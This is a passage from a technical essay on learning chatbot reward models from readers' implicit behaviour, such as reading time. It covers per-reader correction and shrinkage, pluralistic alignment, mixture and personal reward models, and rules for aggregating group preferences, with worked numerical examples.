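
log-odds of acting = f(question, answer) + k

where k is higher for users who copy more. This would require linking each user's conversations over time, which makes the data more sensitive, and collecting enough of them to estimate k. It would also force a choice about what low copying means. If only the propensity network has a user term, the model will tend to explain a group's low copying rate as habit, even when the chatbot serves that group badly. If both networks have one, the model can't tell habit from dissatisfaction without other evidence.

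### Anchoring behaviour with a few ratings

A few explicit ratings from each reader can show which direction of change in their behaviour means approval and how large a change corresponds to one point of liking. If one reader spends 4 seconds longer for each extra point in their ratings and another spends 12, an extra 12 seconds means 3 points for the first and 1 for the second. If a reader spends less time on text they rate higher, the developer can reverse the signal.

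Readers whose times vary more need to give more ratings. Suppose the developer asks each of the two readers to judge five pairs and chooses the direction that fits most of those pairs. This gives the right direction more than 99% of the time for the reader whose times match their preferences in 92% of comparisons, but only 75% of the time for the reader whose times match in 64%. Even 25 pairs would give the right direction for the second reader only about 93% of the time.

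The rated pairs must also vary in difficulty. If the answer a reader prefers happens to be the easier one in every pair, the ratings may show only that the reader is quicker on easy text. Treating faster reading as a sign of preference would then fail when the better answer is harder.

Ratings are an imperfect basis for correcting reading time because, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues, some don't reflect a stable preference. Random mistakes in the ratings weaken their agreement with reading time but don't reverse it. If the steadier reader's stated choices are right 80% of the time, reading time will agree with them in 0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 75% of pairs, which is still more than half.

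Raters' habits are more troublesome than their random mistakes. Workers in IFLLM rarely gave different scores within a session, so their scores could not establish a scale. When Chang and colleagues asked them to compare each answer with the previous one instead, the workers preferred the newer answer in 70% of judgements. The researchers treated this preference as a bias and discarded some of those judgements to balance the data, although the newer answers may have been better. Showing two answers side by side and asking how strongly the reader prefers one would avoid much of this problem.

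*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* instead uses examples in the prompt, and its method assumes that several independent annotators of each type share exactly the same preferences. A developer would have to find such annotators before using the method, which is difficult if the relevant types are unknown.

### Borrowing information from other readers

Most users will give too few ratings for a reliable estimate of their own. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which combines a person's estimate with the average for a larger group:

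final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w grows with the amount of data. In a standard version, w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n), where τ is the standard deviation of the true values across people, σ is the noise in an estimate from one rated pair, and n is the number of pairs. Mixed-effects models with random slopes apply this weighting automatically.

Suppose readers spend an average of 2 seconds longer on an answer for each point of liking, with τ = 2 and σ = 6. For someone who has rated four pairs, w = 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31. Across all readers, shrinkage cuts the typical error from 3 seconds per point to about 1.7, so a developer who cares about overall accuracy should use it.

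Shrinkage can still harm readers who differ from the average. Suppose a reader spends 1 second less reading for each extra point of liking. After four rated pairs, their final estimate will on average be 0.31 × (−1) + 0.69 × 2, or about +1.1, so the system will count their dislikes as likes. They would have to rate more than 18 pairs before the average estimate became negative, or more than 72 if their times were twice as noisy. Shrinkage works worst for people with unusual behaviour, noisy behaviour or little data, and some readers may have all three.

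Shrinking a reader's estimate towards the average of a smaller group can help. If L2 readers spend less time on answers they like, a new L2 reader's estimate would start with the right sign. But that starting point would be wrong for a highly proficient L2 reader, and groups based on measured reading behaviour would also have exceptions.

When the sign remains uncertain, the developer can also leave out a reader's behaviour and use only their ratings. This reduces the reader's influence, but it does less damage than counting their behaviour with the wrong sign. A sensible rule would be to use a reader's behaviour only once their own data give reasonable evidence of its sign, and to report how many readers' behaviour the rule excludes in each group.

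| Correction | What it repairs | What it needs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference or ratio of one reader's times | Baseline speed | Two answers read by the same person | Different responses to difficulty |
| Standardised scores | Baseline and scale | A history for each reader | Less weight for readers with variable times |
| Random intercepts | Most of the baseline | Preference labels and repeated readings | One slope for everyone |
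| Random slopes | Differences in what extra time means | Preference labels and many readings per person | Rough estimates for people with little data |
| Ranking times within each reader | Baseline and scale | Explicit choices, and times that reflect strength of preference | Times that mostly reflect length or other tasks |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | Known differences in propensity | The correct propensity for each group | Large chance errors, and people who never act |
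| ImplicitRM | Differences in propensity between answers | Many logged answers and accurate estimates | Differences in propensity between users |
| Anchoring with ratings | Reversed meaning and scale | Several ratings from each person | Unreliable ratings, and people who never rate |
| Shrinkage | Noisy estimates from little data | A suitable group average | Unusual readers treated like the majority |

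## Learning several reward functions and combining them

Even if a developer corrects every reader's signal, readers may still want different things. A short answer suits one person and frustrates another, so a single score can't be right for both. Pluralistic alignment keeps these differences in the model instead of averaging them. The developer then has to learn what different people want and decide what the chatbot should write when they disagree.

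### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a chatbot could handle disagreement:

- Overton pluralism means giving the whole range of reasonable answers, either separately or combined in one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism means answering from a particular perspective, such as the user's.
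- Distributional pluralism means varying the answers in the same proportions as a target population would.

These definitions fit questions of opinion most naturally, but a developer can also apply them to length, vocabulary and layout. Overton pluralism would then mean giving a detailed version, a plain version and a bulleted version together. If each has 200 words, the average first-language reader needs 2.5 minutes to read all three, and someone who reads 61 words a minute needs almost 10. Including a version for everyone therefore takes the slowest readers the most time. A short plain answer that expands on request would save most of this time.

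Producing such a range has become simpler. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system, combined a base model with models for particular communities and used another model to merge their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to cover several perspectives.

Steering suits differences in style better, because two readers can get different answers to the same question. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steering. But the chatbot has to be told what the reader wants, through a setting or a request, or guess it.

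Distributional pluralism works poorly for style. If 70% of readers want detailed answers and 30% want plain ones, a chatbot that picks a style at random in these proportions gives a reader the right style 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always writing detailed answers would give 70% of readers the style they want. Matching the proportions makes more sense when the answers should represent a population, as when researchers simulate a survey.

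*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that developers should state whether success is defined by the judgements of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. A chatbot could match the average user's taste for long answers and still serve second-language (L2) readers badly.

Automatic evaluation can also work against pluralism. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to judge pairs of answers from MultiPref. The model picked a winner in 74% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. When a request was unclear, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked the user what they meant. A developer who relied on such a judge would favour long answers, even for readers who would rather reply to a short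 question.

### Predicting how much readers disagree

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts a spread of scores for each answer. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and it treats a random reader's score as a draw from that bell curve. The probability that a reader prefers answer A is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

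where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

When Zhang and colleagues tested the original method on real disagreements, it predicted 53% of annotators' preferences in MultiPref and 57% in HelpSteer2, compared with 66% and 68% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The researchers' own version also learns from how strong each preference is. It counts a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear one. Suppose the average difference between two answers is zero. The model's predictions then depend on the standard deviation of the difference, which a single score would not capture. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of readers see a tie and almost nobody has a clear preference. If it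 is 2, only 20% see a tie, and 23% clearly prefer each answer.

This version matched the accuracy of the ordinary model and was better at spotting strong disagreement. The chance that it rated a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random undivisive one was 0.62 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. These results are modest, but the model could help a developer find pairs that need special treatment in training.

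The method works without identifying the annotators, even if each person contributes only one judgement. However, it needs several people's judgements of the same pair, such as the four per pair in MultiPref. Chatbot logs rarely provide these because most answers have only one reader. With behavioural data, a wide spread could come from poor eye tracking rather than differing tastes. Even when readers do disagree, the spread doesn't identify which of them want the plain answer.

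### Finding groups in unlabelled data

A mixture model tries to find out who wants what. It assumes that there are a few types of reader, each with its own reward function, and that the developer doesn't know who belongs to which type. The probability of one person's choices is

P(choices) = Σ w_k × Π σ(r_k(chosen) − r_k(rejected))

where w_k is the share of readers of type k and r_k is that type's reward function. The product (Π) runs over the person's choices and the sum (Σ) over the types. A common way to fit the model alternates between two steps. The developer estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type, then refits each reward function, giving more weight to the people who probably belong to it.

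Learning several reward functions requires several choices from each person. Suppose one type of person prefers plain answers by one unit and an equally common type prefers detailed answers by the same amount, so each picks their favourite style 73% of the time. One choice then identifies a person's type correctly 73% of the time, five choices 88%, and 15 choices 97%.

If the data don't show which choices came from the same person, estimates of the average preference can be far off. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with just two annotators and two answers, no method can always recover the annotators' average preference from pooled choices, even with unlimited data. Suppose 60% of the pooled choices favour answer 1. Both annotators may prefer it by 0.4 units, or one may prefer answer 2 by 1.4 units while the other prefers answer 1 by 10 or 100.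 The average preference is then 0.4, 4.3 or 49 units, but the pooled data look the same in all three cases. Comparisons among enough different answers can remove this ambiguity.

Grouping readers by their behaviour instead of their choices adds another problem. The table shows the average time that four equally common kinds of reader spend on plain and detailed answers of the same length. Everyone spends about 10% longer on the style they like.

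| Reader | Seconds on plain answers | Seconds on detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, prefers plain | 42 | 38 |
| Fast, prefers detailed | 38 | 42 |
| Slow, prefers plain | 94 | 86 |
| Slow, prefers detailed | 86 | 94 |

K-means, a standard clustering method, is designed to minimize the total squared distance between members and their group's average. With one reader of each kind, that total is 80 when readers are grouped by speed and 5,008 when they are grouped by preference, so k-means separates fast readers from slow ones. Each group then has equal numbers of readers with each taste, so the developer gets two reward functions that each rate the styles as equally good.

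Using the ratio of each person's two reading times removes the effect of reading speed. But a slow reader who likes plain answers, and spends longer on detailed ones because they are hard, would still end up in the wrong group.

Similarly, a mixture fitted to preferences inferred from behaviour may represent two people as having different values when the only difference is that one person's behaviour reflects their preferences more clearly.

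### A reward function for each person

Personal reward models estimate each reader's preferences separately while learning from all readers. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts these models by how they use a person's history.

Embedding-based methods turn a person's past choices into a short list of numbers, which the reward model receives along with the answer. In variational preference learning, a method from 2024, the list is uncertain, so the model predicts a range of plausible values for it. Training aims to maximise

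log-probability of the person's choices − penalty for moving away from a typical reader

Like other forms of shrinkage, the penalty keeps people with few recorded choices close to the average, which can misrepresent unusual readers.

Low-rank models assume that a few shared reward functions can describe everyone's tastes:

personal score = w₁ × brevity + w₂ × plainness + w₃ × use of lists

In practice the model learns the shared functions from the data, and they may not have such clear meanings. Only the weights differ between people, so each person needs to provide enough varied comparisons to estimate a few numbers. If all the short answers someone compared were also plain, the model can't estimate the first two weights separately, however many choices that person makes.

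Parameter-based methods adjust part of the model for each user. MRM, a method from 2026, first learns a good starting point from many people, then fine-tunes a set of personal parameters on each user's past choices.

Most tests of personal reward models use artificial readers. Of the three benchmarks in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, two use constructed users who care about different aspects of quality, and the third uses users simulated by combining existing reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is more demanding because both answers in each pair are of high general quality, but only one follows the user's personal criteria. Its scores are also better than those of earlier benchmarks at predicting how useful a reward model is for choosing answers or for training. These tests start from stated or simulated preferences, so they can't show whether a model would learn the right preferences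 from reading behaviour.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses behaviour in the form of response times. The model receives a few of a person's choices and response times in its prompt and learns to predict the ratio of choice to time for a new pair by minimising squared error. In simulations, a simple version without response times was 94% accurate for familiar types of people and 78% accurate for a new type. With response times, accuracy fell to 88% for familiar types and rose to 89% for the new type.

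In another test of the method, 42 people chose between pairs of foods. Adding response times raised accuracy from 58.1% to 60.5% with four examples from the new type of person, and from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16. This is encouraging, but the model also received each participant's ratings of the foods, and recognising a food takes far less time than reading two answers. The method takes the direction of a preference from an explicit choice, so a slow reader's times can't reverse it.

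### Rules for combining preferences

If the chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, the developer needs a rule for combining the groups' scores. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much two groups like four versions of an answer. Group A has 60% of the readers and group B has 40%.

| Version | Group A | Group B | Average over all readers | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
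| Detailed | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 3 |
| Standard | 9 | 5 | 7.4 | 5 |
| Dense | 8 | 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Plain | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |

Three common rules choose three different versions:

- The average rule chooses the standard version, which has the highest average score.
- The max-min rule chooses the plain version because it looks for the answer that the less satisfied group likes most.
- Majority voting chooses the detailed version, since 60% of readers prefer it to each of the others except the dense one, which everybody likes less.

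Pooled reward models follow the Borda count, which also chooses the detailed version here if readers always pick the answer they like better. But Procaccia and colleagues show that adding near-copies of an answer to the data can change the learned scores substantially. They propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

Max-min is the basis of MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024 to protect minorities. It compares how satisfied the groups are, which requires more information than the order and strength of each group's preferences. Bradley–Terry scores show only differences between answers, so the developer has to choose a zero point for each group. If the developer subtracts each group's average score in the example, the max-min choice changes from the plain version to the standard one. The average rule still favours the standard version, because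 changing a group's zero point adds the same amount to every answer's score, but it does require both groups' points to be the same size.

Group-robust optimisation works on prediction errors instead of satisfaction. It trains a model to make the largest error of any group as small as possible. In the example where A's records favour answer 1 in 88% of cases and B's in 38%, a group's average error for a score difference d is

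error = log(1 + e^d) − p × d

where p is the share of the group's records that favour answer 1. At d = 0, both groups have an error of 0.69. Raising d increases B's error, and lowering it increases A's, so the method scores the answers equally. This is the right result, and it doesn't depend on the groups' sizes or on how sharp their signals are. The developer does need to know which group each record came from.

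### How much pooled learning can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculate how far a method that learns from pooled choices can fall short of the best average satisfaction. They assume that each reader's liking for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that everyone's choices have the same sharpness β. They define a method's distortion as

best possible average liking / average liking that the method achieves

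in the worst case, with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that readers could be twice as satisfied on average.

They prove that if each reader makes only one choice, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The limit is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.07 for β = 4 and about 5 for β = 10. It rises with β because more deterministic choices reveal less about how strongly people feel.

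The proof uses a small group with a strong preference. Suppose β = 4, and 2% of readers have a liking of 1 for a plain answer and 0 for all others. The other 98% have a liking of 0 for the plain answer and 0.01 for the others. The minority almost always picks the plain answer, while the majority's choices are close to random. Taken together, readers choose each answer in any pair almost exactly half the time. The plain answer's average liking is 0.020, about twice the 0.0098 of the others, but the data contain no sign of this.

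Ordinary RLHF and DPO can do worse than the limit. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, their distortion grows at least in proportion to β, which is about twice the limit when β is large. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially when most comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never writes. The scores of the other answers then depend mainly on how they did against that one, and the penalty forces the trained model to choose among answers whose scores may be in the wrong order.

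Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit, with or without the penalty. It models two chatbots competing for readers' choices and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. When the pooled choices form a cycle, as in the example by Dong and colleagues, no set of scores can fit them. A chatbot trained with Nash learning can still give each of the three answers a third of the time.

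More information can also overcome the limit. Echenique and colleagues show that response times can reduce the distortion to 1 if everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing and reading delays don't vary.

Brodkey and colleagues instead use information about readers' groups. Their method, GLHF, learns a mix of answers for each group and combines the mixes for people who belong to several groups. It needs only one comparison per person, but the developer must know everyone's groups in training and in use. For each group, it guarantees that distortion relative to the best single mix for that group stays within the same limit. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the method is free to choose, the distortion approaches 1.

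The researchers tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with overlapping groups based on traits such as age and expertise. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups, which means that group got about 93% of its best achievable satisfaction instead of 78%. Serving each coffee equally often, with no training, gave a distortion of 1.12. Learning from the whole population raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups.

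In a second test, which is closer to differences in reading, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing people with different ages, education levels, technical backgrounds and preferred writing styles. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with GLHF and 1.36 with Nash learning. This shows that the method can use such differences when they exist, but simulated readers can't show how large those differences are among real people.

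### What happens when a signal is reversed

Most of these methods were designed for explicit choices, so they assume that each group's data reflect what it wants. The next table tests this assumption with the earlier example of two equal-sized groups, where A prefers answer 1 and B prefers answer 2 by the same amount. A's signal sharpness is always 2. Max-min may mix answers, and each group's scores average zero.

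| Method | B's signal is weak (β = 0.5) | B's signal is reversed (β = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | Answer 1 leads by 0.53 | Answer 1 leads by 1.11 |
| Average of two separate reward models | Answer 1 leads by 0.75 | Answer 1 leads by 1.25 |
| Group-robust optimisation | Tie | Answer 1 leads by 0.5 |
| Max-min | Each answer half the time | Answer 1 every time |
| A separate answer for each group | B gets answer 2 | B gets answer 1 |

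When B's signal is weak but points the right way, the last three methods solve the problem. Simply averaging two separate reward models makes the problem worse than pooling does, because A's scores are on a larger scale. When B's signal is reversed, every method favours answer 1, which B likes less. Max-min chooses it every time, whatever the zero points, because it appears better for both groups.

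The reversal also hides the disagreement between the groups, because both groups' records now favour answer 1. A distributional or mixture model would therefore represent the two groups as agreeing on the better answer and differing only in how strongly they prefer it.

Max-min can do more harm than ignoring B. In the example with four versions, suppose B's readers linger on difficult text and the system counts this as liking, so that a true score of u appears as 10 − u. B seems to give the dense version 9, the detailed version 7, the standard version 5 and the plain version 3. If max-min has to choose one version, it picks the dense one, which appears to give both groups at least 8. B's true score for that version is 1, the lowest of its four. Majority voting would still choose the detailed version, which both groups prefer to the dense one. Max-min would also choose the detailed version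 if each group's average were set to zero, so the extra harm depends on where the zero points are set.

Personalisation doesn't protect B either, because a chatbot that gave each group its apparent favourite would send B the dense version. The developer therefore has to establish the direction of B's signal first, for example by collecting a few ratings from each reader.

Once the direction is right, giving each group its own answer works best for differences in style. In the four-version example, A would get the detailed version and B the plain one, for an average score of 8.8, compared with 7.4 for the best single version. If everyone must get the same answer and the groups are known, group-robust optimisation or max-min can stop the group with the sharper signal from dominating. If the groups are unknown, a mixture model needs perhaps 15 informative choices from each person. With less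 data, a developer may only be able to flag divisive answers and ask readers which version they want.

### Reading needs and values

Giving different groups separate answers can stereotype people. A chatbot that simplified its answers for everyone it took to be an L2 reader would annoy many fluent L2 readers. GLHF's guarantee wouldn't prevent this, because it covers a group's average satisfaction, not each member's. A setting that any reader can change avoids most of the problem, and the developer doesn't need to infer anyone's first language or diagnosis.

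Separate answers may also differ in quality. A plain version of medical advice could leave out a warning that the detailed version includes. Small groups are at greater risk because the model learns less about them. Under GLHF's guarantee, reaching a given precision for a group that makes up 5% of users takes about 20 times as many total users as reaching it for the whole population. Developers should check that every version contains the same essential facts, since a satisfied reader may not notice what is missing.

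This check depends on distinguishing reading needs from values. Reading needs, such as shorter sentences or larger headings, concern how someone can take in the content, while values concern what the content should be, such as whether the chatbot should help with a risky request. Readers with different needs can each get a suitable layout with little effect on anyone else, so there is no need to choose one layout by vote. A disagreement about safety may require one rule for everyone, and then the choice between average, max-min and majority rules matters.

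Preference data often mix how much content readers want with how simply they want it worded. Zhang and colleagues examined one disagreement over two explanations of Schrödinger's cat that differed in technical depth, written for someone who wasn't sure what the term meant. An annotator who chose the simpler one may have wanted less physics, or the same physics in easier words. A reward model trained only on which answer won can't separate these reasons, so it may reward answers with less content when the reader only needs plainer wording.

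A developer can separate a reader's preference for plain wording from their preference for fewer facts by changing one feature at a time. Some pairs of answers would give the same facts in plain and dense wording, and others would be equally plain but differ in how many facts they contain. If a language learner chooses the plain wording in nine of ten pairs and the fuller answer in eight of ten, they want detailed answers in simple language. A model that had learned that second-language readers prefer short answers would serve this learner badly. The learner may also need plain wording less as their English improves, so the chatbot should ask again from time to time.
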